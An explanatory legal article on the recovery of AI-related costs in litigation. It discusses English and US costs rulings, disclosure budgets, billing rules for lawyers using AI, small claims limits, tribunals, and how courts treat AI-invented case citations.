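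Some writers think that checking AI output can cancel out the time AI saves. Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal academic, calls this the verification-value paradox, and Colliander notes that the US lawyer Michael Berman has applied it to *Flux Drive*. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) quotes the claim that efficiency gains "will be met by a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" what the AI produces. Checking takes little time for low-stakes tasks but a great deal for core legal work.

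Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to research and write an argument by hand. With AI, the first draft takes one hour and cites 15 authorities. The lawyer spends 20 minutes reading and checking each authority, or five hours, and another hour correcting the draft. The total is seven hours, so the tool has saved 30% of the time, although someone who looked only at the first draft would think it had saved 90%. If each authority took 32 minutes to check, the total would be ten hours and the saving would disappear.

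The right comparison is between total research time with AI and without it, because a lawyer who researches by hand also reads the cases. Checking AI's output adds time only to the extent that it goes beyond that ordinary reading. The paradox also lacks good evidence. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique from a practitioner's point of view, points out that Yuvaraj's article does not rest on robust new data, as Yuvaraj admits. The paradox is a good reason for a court not to assume that AI saved a particular number of hours, but it does not show that AI saved no time.

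Clients who insist on the cheapest method may not get the best work. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) describes *Hill v. Foundation Media*, a New York copyright case in which the judge questioned the defendant's lawyers about quotations and a citation that might have come from unchecked AI output. He imposed no sanctions but called the episode a "wakeup call". He warned clients against requiring lawyers to write briefs with AI just to save money, and suggested that firms consider having a person write the first draft so that young lawyers learn to draft.

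A firm that took this advice could defend spending more hours than an AI-assisted draft would need, at least in a difficult case. But its opponent could fairly object to paying for a junior lawyer's training. The judge in *Hill* was concerned with the quality of legal work and was not deciding who should pay for it.

### The disclosure budget in the Patents Court

In the English case, a party wanted the court to cut a defendant's disclosure budget before the lawyers had done the work, on the basis that AI should make it cheaper. Lee reports that Richards J, sitting in the Patents Court, refused, for reasons Lee considers similar to those the Tenth Circuit later gave. Lee discusses the ruling when asking whether a party can say that its opponent should use AI more, which is a different complaint from Flux Drive's.

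The case is almost certainly *Parsons v Convatec*, in which Richards J ruled on both sides' budgets on 30 January 2026. His later judgment in *David Parsons v Convatec Limited* (2026) gives the background. Dr Parsons worked for 32 years at Convatec, which makes wound dressings. He says the company used his inventions in several successful products, and he claims compensation of 10% to 15% of the value of their sales. Convatec says that on his own figures the claim could be worth up to £366 million.

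A claim like this produces a lot of documents. *Parsons v Convatec Limited*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 11 South Square, reports that the judge thought Convatec was likely to incur substantial disclosure costs. Convatec also had to answer the claim that each invention and patent, and any combination of them, had brought it an "outstanding benefit".

In costs budgeting, each side estimates what it will spend on each phase of the case, such as disclosure, witness statements and the trial. The judge then approves a figure for each phase. Richards J explained that the judge asks whether the figure falls within the range of reasonable and proportionate costs, and does not carry out a detailed assessment in advance. If the court later assesses the winner's costs on the standard basis, it can depart from the approved budget only for a good reason, so anyone who wants to argue that AI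 should reduce the cost of disclosure has a strong incentive to do so at the budget stage.

At that stage, nobody has recorded any time for the future work, so the objecting party has to show that the estimate is too high rather than point to an inflated entry. A disclosure company's quotation for reviewing the same documents with AI would help, as would the objecting party's own lower estimate for reviewing a similar quantity of documents. A general claim that AI makes document review cheaper proves much less, because the estimate may already be based on using AI. Even if it isn't, the cost of a slower method can still fall within the reasonable range.

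AI also affects only some of the work. Holland & Knight (2026), a US law firm, notes in its discussion of *Schulte v. LinkedIn* that collecting and storing large amounts of data remains expensive, however quickly AI can read it. That case, a Californian decision from June 2026, concerned discovery, the American equivalent of disclosure. The court treated a generative AI review tool as a form of technology-assisted review, document-sorting software that US courts had dealt with in earlier cases.

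For example, a party might budget £400,000 for disclosure: £150,000 to collect and store the documents, £150,000 for a first review, and £100,000 for senior lawyers to deal with the difficult ones. If AI cut the cost of the first review by 80%, it would save £120,000, or 30% of the budget. A judge who took 80% off the whole budget would leave £80,000, which is less than the £150,000 needed for collection and storage.

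Lawyers may also need more senior people to supervise the software. Lawyers for a former chief executive of the cosmetics company Lush were using AI to review documents, yet their estimate for disclosure rose from about £500,000 to over £1.1 million. City AM's *Ex-Lush chief’s lawyers hike costs* attributes the rise in their fees partly to the firm's refusal to let junior staff train its AI model. These were the sums the lawyers asked for, so they do not show that a reasonable firm would have spent as much.

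There is still a good case for expecting disclosure to become cheaper. Legal Futures' *AI could revolutionise lawyers’ approach to costs, says judge* reports that an English judge expects specialist legal AI to bring a "very substantial reduction in costs" and named disclosure as one area where it could reduce them. She was more doubtful about complex legal research. Hogan, writing on the Law Society's website, expects the effects to appear first in document-heavy cases and in high-volume claims that repeatedly raise the same issues.

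If that happens, the range of reasonable costs should fall. A budget that assumes junior lawyers will read every email might be acceptable in 2026 and excessive a few years later, once judges have seen what other parties pay. Richards J's ruling should not stop a court from reaching that conclusion on better evidence.

A party also cannot expect a large disclosure budget without explaining it. gexall (2026), on the blog Civil Litigation Brief, describes a claimant that wanted to increase its budget after the trial. The claimant had not tried to explain why it needed to spend the price of an average UK house on additional disclosure. The judge refused the increase, although the defendant had not opposed it.

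An approved budget also does not guarantee payment. Under English law, a winning party normally cannot recover more from the loser than it owes its own lawyers. If Convatec won and its solicitors had charged it less because AI made disclosure cheaper than expected, Dr Parsons would benefit.

### What lawyers may charge their own clients

The rules on billing clients therefore affect what losing parties pay. The American Bar Association, the largest professional body for US lawyers, addressed AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. According to AI for Lawyers' *Why Legal Fees Aren’t Going Down Despite AI Adoption*, the main principle is that lawyers who charge by the hour must bill for their actual time, so a lawyer who uses AI to finish a ten-hour task in three hours cannot charge for ten.

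The opinion illustrates this with a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool to produce a draft. The lawyer can charge for those 15 minutes and for reviewing the draft, but normally not for learning to use the tool, although this may be different if the client asked for that particular product. If AI makes the work much faster, it may also be unreasonable to charge the same fixed fee as before.

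The opinion treats the price of the tool itself in a way close to the English distinction between an overhead and a disbursement. AI built into a firm's word processor to improve grammar is an overhead. But if an outside company charges a firm each time it uses a tool, and the firm uses it to review thousands of contracts for one client, the firm can ordinarily pass on the actual cost. Lawyers have to tell clients about such charges, preferably before starting work. The opinion is guidance and does not bind courts, but it supports the idea that payment for technology used in one case can be an expense of that case. The tenants' subscription is a less clear example than the contract review because they paid by the month rather than by use.

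English solicitors' code of conduct also requires them to give clients the best possible information about how they will charge and what a case is likely to cost. A client who thinks a bill is too high can ask the court to assess it. Lee refers to guidance on billing and reading time from the courts, the Law Society and the Legal Aid Agency, which runs legal aid in England and Wales. Reading time is likely to cause disputes, since AI can summarise a thousand pages in minutes but a lawyer may still need to read the important ones in full.

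Solicitors can rarely use a free AI tool instead of a paid one. According to Regan, the Upper Tribunal said that lawyers breach confidentiality when they put client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT, and recommended closed tools, which do not place the information in the public domain.

A firm that passes on an outside charge may be tempted to add a mark-up. Regan reports that *JXX v Archibald* (2026) was about whether a medical reporting agency had to show the expert's fee and its own charge separately on each invoice. One agency's mark-ups had ranged from 20% to 104%. Senior Costs Judge Rowley rejected all the solutions put to him and limited the recoverable mark-up to 25%, although an appeal was possible. The decision did not involve AI, but a paying party could use it to challenge a large mark-up on an AI service resold by an agency or technology supplier.

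These rules have not yet made legal services noticeably cheaper. Emerging Europe's *AI and the legal services ecosystem* describes a survey of 657 in-house legal professionals in 30 countries by the Association of Corporate Counsel and Everlaw, a legal technology company. Nearly 60% had seen no noticeable savings from their outside lawyers' use of AI, and 58% said firms had not adjusted their prices to reflect it. Research by Axiom, which supplies lawyers to companies, found that only 6% of firms passed efficiency gains on as lower fees, while 34% charged more for AI-enhanced work. Axiom and Everlaw both sell alternatives to traditional ways of working, so they have an interest in these results.

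The figures could mean that checking uses up most of the time saved, or that firms are saving time and keeping the benefit. A firm can keep the benefit while recording its hours accurately if it raises its hourly rate. If a task that used to take ten hours at £300 an hour now takes six hours at £500, the client still pays £3,000.

Large clients can negotiate lower bills. Colliander reports that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have told their law firms that bills should shrink as AI takes over routine work, and that explicit AI discounts began to appear in tenders for legal work in 2026. A losing party lacks that bargaining power because it did not choose the winner's lawyers or agree their rate, so it has to rely on the court. In England, it can compare the new rate of £500 with the guideline rates, which may be easier than proving that six hours should have been four. The winner's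 firm would then have to justify charging more than the guideline, perhaps by showing that the work was unusually difficult. Using AI would not be a good reason on its own, since the guideline rates already cover a firm's overheads.

### Who had to prove what

The three rulings dealt with different requests:

| Case | What the party wanted | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flux Drive* | Lower fees because the winner's lawyers had used AI | After the work | Refused, because there was no evidence of unreasonable hours |
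| Richards J's budget ruling | A smaller disclosure budget because AI should make the work cheaper | Before the work | Refused on that basis |
| *Foster and Hitchens* | Repayment of the price of an AI tool | After the work | Allowed, on evidence of how the tenants had used it |

The judges treated AI consistently. None assumed that it must save money, or that a party who uses it should automatically recover more or less. Flux Drive could not reduce a bill by pointing out that the other side had used AI, and Foster and Hitchens could not have increased theirs merely by producing a receipt for the subscription.

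In *Flux Drive*, however, the losing party had to prove that the fees were too high, whereas on the English standard basis the losing party gets the benefit of any doubt. An English costs judge who was unsure whether a solicitor needed six hours for AI-assisted research would have to reduce the time, even if the losing party could not prove that four hours would have been enough.

This might not have helped Flux Drive much. The judge needs a reason to doubt a particular item, and suggesting that AI must have saved time is not enough. English solicitors also sign a certificate that their bill is accurate, which courts normally accept unless something casts doubt on it. But a losing party who could show that an entry looked too long would be better off in England than in Colorado, because the winner would then have to explain it.

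The tenants had to account for their use of AI in more detail than the lawyers in *Flux Drive* did, which may seem unfair. Part of the explanation is that the tenants claimed the price of the tool, while the dispute in *Flux Drive* was about hours of work. The trial court had also examined the firm's time records, and lawyers who falsify such records can lose the right to practise. A law firm that claimed the price of an AI tool as a separate item should have to produce the same kind of evidence as the tenants did.

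A solicitor's claim for such a tool would probably face harder questions, too. Suppose a solicitor claims £1,488 for a research tool as a disbursement, plus ten hours of research at £250 an hour. The opponent could point to two items that seem to cover the same work, which Flux Drive could not do. The solicitor would have to explain why the case needed both, for instance because the tool found the relevant judgments and the solicitor spent the ten hours reading them. If the research would have taken ten hours without the tool, a court would have good reason to refuse the £1,488.

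## Which other litigants could recover the cost of an AI tool

Sweeting J had no earlier decision on AI subscriptions to follow, so other litigants in person will now rely on his decision. Some of them will still recover nothing, even if the purchase was sensible, because the loser in many small claims and tribunal cases does not normally pay for expenses of this kind.

### What other judges have to follow

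In England and Wales, a lower court must follow a higher court's decision on a point of law, so the legal part of the ruling in *Foster and Hitchens* binds County Court judges, who hear many of the cases that people bring or defend without lawyers. Other High Court judges do not have to follow it, but the Supreme Court said in *Willers v Joyce (No 2)* (2016) that they should generally follow each other's decisions unless they have a powerful reason not to. The Court of Appeal can disagree with Sweeting J.

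The ruling seems to settle two points of law for the County Court. A litigant who buys an AI tool and does the legal work with it has not paid for legal services under CPR 46.5, but the price of the tool can be a disbursement if it passes the ordinary test. A district judge can no longer refuse such a claim just because law firms treat research subscriptions as an overhead.

The decision on whether £1,488 was reasonable and proportionate depended on the facts and binds nobody else, so another judge could allow half the cost in a similar case. Rose reports that Sweeting J called the question fact-specific and stressed that litigants would not automatically recover the cost of a subscription.

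The two parts overlap, because the judge took into account that the tenants had bought the tool for this litigation. A losing party can therefore try to distinguish the ruling by pointing to a difference that justifies another result. It can also cite *Agassi*, in which the Court of Appeal asked what solicitors normally pay others to do. A County Court judge faced with both decisions would probably follow Sweeting J, who dealt with this kind of expense, and leave any conflict to a higher court.

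There was no sign of an appeal in early December 2026. The usual deadline for seeking permission to appeal is 21 days after the decision, which would be 10 December unless the judge set a different date. An appeal over £1,488 would cost the housing association far more than it could save. A large landlord or an insurer that expects many such claims has more reason to pay for a test case.

### Small claims

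The small claims track is a simplified procedure, normally for claims worth up to £10,000. Under CPR 27.14, which is in the Ministry of Justice's *PART 27*, the court can order the loser to pay only what is on a short list. The Ministry of Justice's *PRACTICE DIRECTION 27A* sets the limits for some of the items. A winner can usually claim:

- court fees and the fixed costs of issuing the claim
- reasonable travel and overnight expenses for a hearing
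- up to £95 a day for earnings or leave lost by attending
- up to £750 for each expert
- up to £260 for legal advice and assistance, but only if the case included a claim for an injunction or specific performance (an order to carry out a contract).

An AI subscription is not on the list. Calling it a disbursement wouldn't make it recoverable, because the restriction covers the winner's "costs, fees and expenses". It isn't an expert's fee either, because those fees are for evidence given with the court's permission.

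A litigant has a slightly better chance of recovering the cost of an AI tool as part of the sum of up to £260 for legal advice and assistance. A tenant who wants the court to make a landlord repair a boiler may be claiming specific performance, and could argue that the tool provided legal assistance. But a court would probably hold that "legal advice and assistance" means help from a lawyer, as "legal services" does in CPR 46.5.

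Foster and Hitchens avoided these limits because possession claims do not normally go to the small claims track, even if the arrears are small. Claims for unlawful eviction from a home can't go there either, whatever their value. Most tenants' claims about repairs stay on the track only if the cost of the work and any other damages are each no more than £1,000. The ruling may therefore help a tenant with a modest housing claim, but not someone suing a builder for £9,000.

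If a small claim ends before the court has allocated it to a track, the judge may also limit the costs to what the small claims track would have allowed, under the Ministry of Justice's rules on special costs cases. If the court moves a claim from the small claims track to another one, the new track's costs rules apply as if the claim had been there from the start, so the cost of a tool bought before the move may become recoverable.

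The limit still applies to a litigant who wins on appeal. In a judgment published by BAILII, a free database of court decisions, the Court of Appeal held that CPR 27.14 applied even to an appeal to that court. The judge made no order for costs and said he regretted it.

### Garfield AI and the student who beat SSE

Paying a fee to Garfield AI, a regulated law firm, is closer to paying for legal services than buying a research tool is. As gexall notes, a litigant in person in *Reeves v Pickton* could not recover the costs of an entity that was not a firm of solicitors. That objection should not apply to Garfield.

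Garfield specialises in debts of up to £10,000, according to the Law Gazette, and most claims of that size belong on the small claims track. The freelancer who won £7,000 at Wandsworth County Court in May 2026 paid the firm about £400. If hers was a small claim, as the amount suggests, she could not normally recover that fee, however the court classified it, but she would still have kept about 94% of the award. The judgment is unpublished, so the track and any costs order remain uncertain.

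She may not have been a litigant in person. Computer Weekly reports that Garfield did all the legal work before the trial and then instructed a barrister. If the firm was formally acting for her, then in a larger case its fee would be an ordinary legal cost, and the two-thirds cap on what litigants in person can recover would not apply.

Lyle Hopkins, an Oxford doctoral student, ran his own case. The energy company SSE wanted £1,091 from him over a defunct electricity meter. He used general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to prepare a bundle of more than 100 pages, a skeleton argument and a plan for cross-examination. When SSE served evidence late, he answered it within a day. Rose reports that the judge declared he did not owe the money and awarded him £750 for distress and inconvenience, plus interest and expenses.

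In a small claim, "expenses" would normally mean items such as the court fee and travel, so the word is not evidence that SSE paid for his chatbots. A subscription like the tenants' would have cost him almost twice his £750 award, which would have been hard to justify as proportionate even in a court that could allow it.

Hopkins's best route to further costs would have been the exception that applies when the other side has behaved unreasonably. *Elizabeth Stevens on The Recovery of Costs in the Small Claims Track* (2017) explains that the Court of Appeal took the meaning of "unreasonably" from *Ridehalgh v Horsefield*, a case on lawyers who waste costs. The main question under that test is whether the conduct has a reasonable explanation.

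The exception is narrow, but awards under it can be large. *Costs recovered in the Small Claims Track from an unreasonable Litigant*, by the law firm RPC, describes a claimant who refused to amend or withdraw sprawling allegations of dishonesty. She had to pay £17,500, almost twice the value of her claim. RPC calls the threshold very high, particularly when the party who would have to pay has no lawyer. SSE had a barrister, and Hopkins found several errors in its filed defence. Those errors would probably have helped him more than SSE's use of debt collectors, because they concerned how SSE conducted the case.

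Hopkins had also turned down an offer from SSE higher than the award, because it came with confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. Under CPR 27.14, rejecting an offer is not unreasonable in itself, although the court can take it into account. If a judge found that a company in SSE's position had behaved unreasonably, the winner could ask for further costs and rely on *Foster and Hitchens* to include the cost of an AI tool.

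### Fixed costs in larger claims

For many claims worth between £10,000 and £100,000, the court uses fixed recoverable costs instead of assessing the winner's legal work item by item. These are set sums that depend mainly on the value and complexity of the claim and the stage it reached. Doughty Street Chambers notes that a new intermediate track came into force on 1 October 2023 and changed the rules on allocation and fixed costs, with some exceptions.

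The fixed sums pay for legal work, and Part 45 of the Civil Procedure Rules deals with disbursements separately. A litigant in person could therefore argue that the subscription is recoverable in addition to them. On that argument, if the fixed costs for a represented party were £6,000 and the two-thirds cap applied to that figure, a litigant in person could recover up to £4,000 for time, plus the £1,488 subscription.

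Under fixed costs, the paying party would argue that the fixed sum already covers legal research, and that the scheme is meant to let both sides know in advance what they may have to pay. This objection is stronger than it was in *Foster and Hitchens*, where the judge could decide what was reasonable. A claim for an AI tool would probably be harder to win under fixed costs, but no court seems to have decided the point.

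### Employment and property tribunals

In an employment tribunal, each side normally bears its own costs. The tribunal can make an exception, mainly where someone has behaved unreasonably or pursued a case with no reasonable prospect of success. Even then, a winner without a representative would usually get a preparation time order, which covers time spent on the case at an hourly rate. The order would probably not cover a subscription to an AI tool, because that is an expense rather than time spent.

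The property tribunal (the Property Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal) hears disputes about rent and service charges, among other things. In most residential cases it can award costs only against someone who behaved unreasonably in the proceedings, although it can order one side to refund the other's tribunal fees. A tenant whose service charge dispute reaches the High Court in a possession case may therefore recover the price of an AI tool, while a tenant with a similar complaint before the tribunal may recover nothing.

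A tenant can still end up better off financially. Wilkins (2026), in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court*, describes a south London tenant, David, who challenged a rent increase of £17.92 a month. He looked up similar properties on the website Zoopla and used AI to draft his paperwork, compile the evidence and check his work. The tribunal decided he was already paying too much and cut his rent by about £210 ($279) a month.

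That would save him about £2,520 a year. If he had bought the same subscription as Foster and Hitchens, he would have been about £1,000 better off after a year, even without recovering any of its cost. A tenant who defeated an increase of £17.92 a month would save £215 a year and would need a much cheaper tool to come out ahead.

### Six test claims

The answers below are predictions. Each assumes that the litigant won, has a costs order on the standard basis, and is in a court that can allow this kind of expense.

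| Claim | Likely result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot at £20 a month | Allowed, at least in part | Whether the litigant subscribed for the case |
| A yearly plan bought before the dispute | Refused | The litigant would have paid for it anyway |
| A yearly plan used for several matters | A share, or nothing for a regular litigant | Whether records show how much use was for this case |
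| A tool that invented an authority | Reduced or refused if the litigant filed it | Whether the litigant checked the output |
| A tool with no record of use | Refused | Lack of evidence that it helped with the case |
| A tool bought by a client who has a lawyer | Refused | The client is not a litigant in person |

### A cheap chatbot or an existing subscription

Sweeting J gave the tenants credit for choosing a specialist tool over a general chatbot. He probably meant this as one sign that their choice was sensible, though an opponent could read it as a requirement to buy a specialist tool. Such a requirement would wrongly reward litigants for choosing the more expensive product, because someone who spent £1,488 on a specialist tool could recover everything, while someone who did the same work with a £240 chatbot would recover nothing.

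The lower price also makes the expense easier to justify as proportionate. Judges' warnings about general chatbots count against recovering it, but Hopkins's preparation shows how much a careful user can now do with one. He found later models better than the old version of ChatGPT he used at first, which invented more material and was poor at checking the law. He still advises people to check every reference.

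The harder question is whether the litigant bought the chatbot for the case, since people also use general chatbots for things like work and study. Hopkins was an experienced AI user and a part-time software engineer, so he might well have used any subscription for other purposes too. Someone who subscribed after receiving a claim form and cancelled after the hearing would have a much stronger argument.

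A litigant usually can't recover the cost of a subscription that began before the dispute. If a woman takes out a yearly subscription for her business in January and her landlord sues her in June, the case has not cost her anything extra. She might recover the cost of a renewal if she can show that she would otherwise have cancelled.

If a litigant used the tool for several disputes, a judge could divide the price between them. If her records showed that 60% of the use related to the case she won, that case's share of a £1,488 plan would be about £893. But the more cases a subscription covers, the more it resembles a law firm's library. CPR 46.5 also treats a company that acts without a lawyer as a litigant in person. A landlord that ran all its possession claims with one AI subscription would probably have to treat it as an overhead, and could not use *Foster and Hitchens* to charge each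 tenant a share.

### An invented authority

An AI tool can cite a case that doesn't exist and still be useful. If the litigant looks up the citation, finds nothing and leaves it out, the mistake harms nobody. The court should allow the expense if the rest of the output helped, just as it would if a search in a law library had turned up nothing useful.

The position is different if the litigant files the false case. Leathes Prior's *The case of the fake cases* describes a claimant whose litigation friend, a person who conducts a case on someone else's behalf, was not legally qualified. The claimant relied on a decision that did not exist, and had earlier cited a Court of Appeal judgment in a dispute that never went beyond Bolton County Court. The judge said false citations were just as unsatisfactory from a litigant in person or litigation friend as from a lawyer, although the sanction might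 differ.

*Hancox v Sutherland* involved a 300-page skeleton argument written by AI. The Employment Appeal Tribunal judge expected people without lawyers to check such documents as thoroughly as they reasonably can. BCLP adds that they cannot leave the checking to their opponents. A costs judge would probably apply a similar standard.

The judge could refuse to award the cost of the tool or make the litigant pay for the extra work the false citation caused. If the other side's solicitor spent three hours looking for the case at £250 an hour, a £750 deduction would reduce a £1,488 claim to £738. Refusing the whole sum would be fairer if the false citation was central to the argument. One false citation among 20 good ones would justify a smaller deduction, particularly if the litigant withdrew it promptly.

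### A winner with no record of use

Sympathy for someone without a lawyer may not make up for missing evidence, because the paying party gets the benefit of any doubt. New Law Journal's *No escape from costs compliance for litigants in person* (2025) describes a litigant who succeeded on some points but lost out financially by failing to follow the costs procedure, despite the costs judge's sympathy.

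An invoice, a dated list of searches and two or three saved drafts should be enough evidence for a subscription of this size. If the provider has deleted the search history, a witness statement might make up for the missing record, as one helped to do for the locum doctor in *Ziga v Yarnold*. A litigant who says only that the tool was "very helpful" would have a much weaker claim.

### A client who already has a lawyer

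CPR 46.5 applies only to litigants in person. A client who pays a solicitor and also buys a research tool to follow the case or check the solicitor's advice would probably have to bear the cost of the tool. gexall describes a 2026 decision on a company that had lawyers for an appeal and also claimed for its own employee's time. On an assessment, such a company can recover its legal costs but not the costs of being a litigant. A client's private AI subscription looks like a cost of being a litigant.

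The answer could change if the client had a lawyer for only part of the case. Someone who prepared a defence alone with an AI tool and hired a solicitor two months before trial could claim the tool's cost for the months when she was a litigant in person. A litigant who hires a barrister only to speak at the hearing may be able to claim both the barrister's fee and the cost of the tool, because Agassi remained a litigant in person even though a barrister argued his appeal.

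If a represented client's case needs a special AI tool, the solicitor should warn the client that the other side might not have to pay for it, then buy it and claim it as a disbursement. Under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction, a court presumes that an unusual cost was unreasonable as between solicitor and client if the client wasn't warned. The solicitor could then have to pay for the tool.
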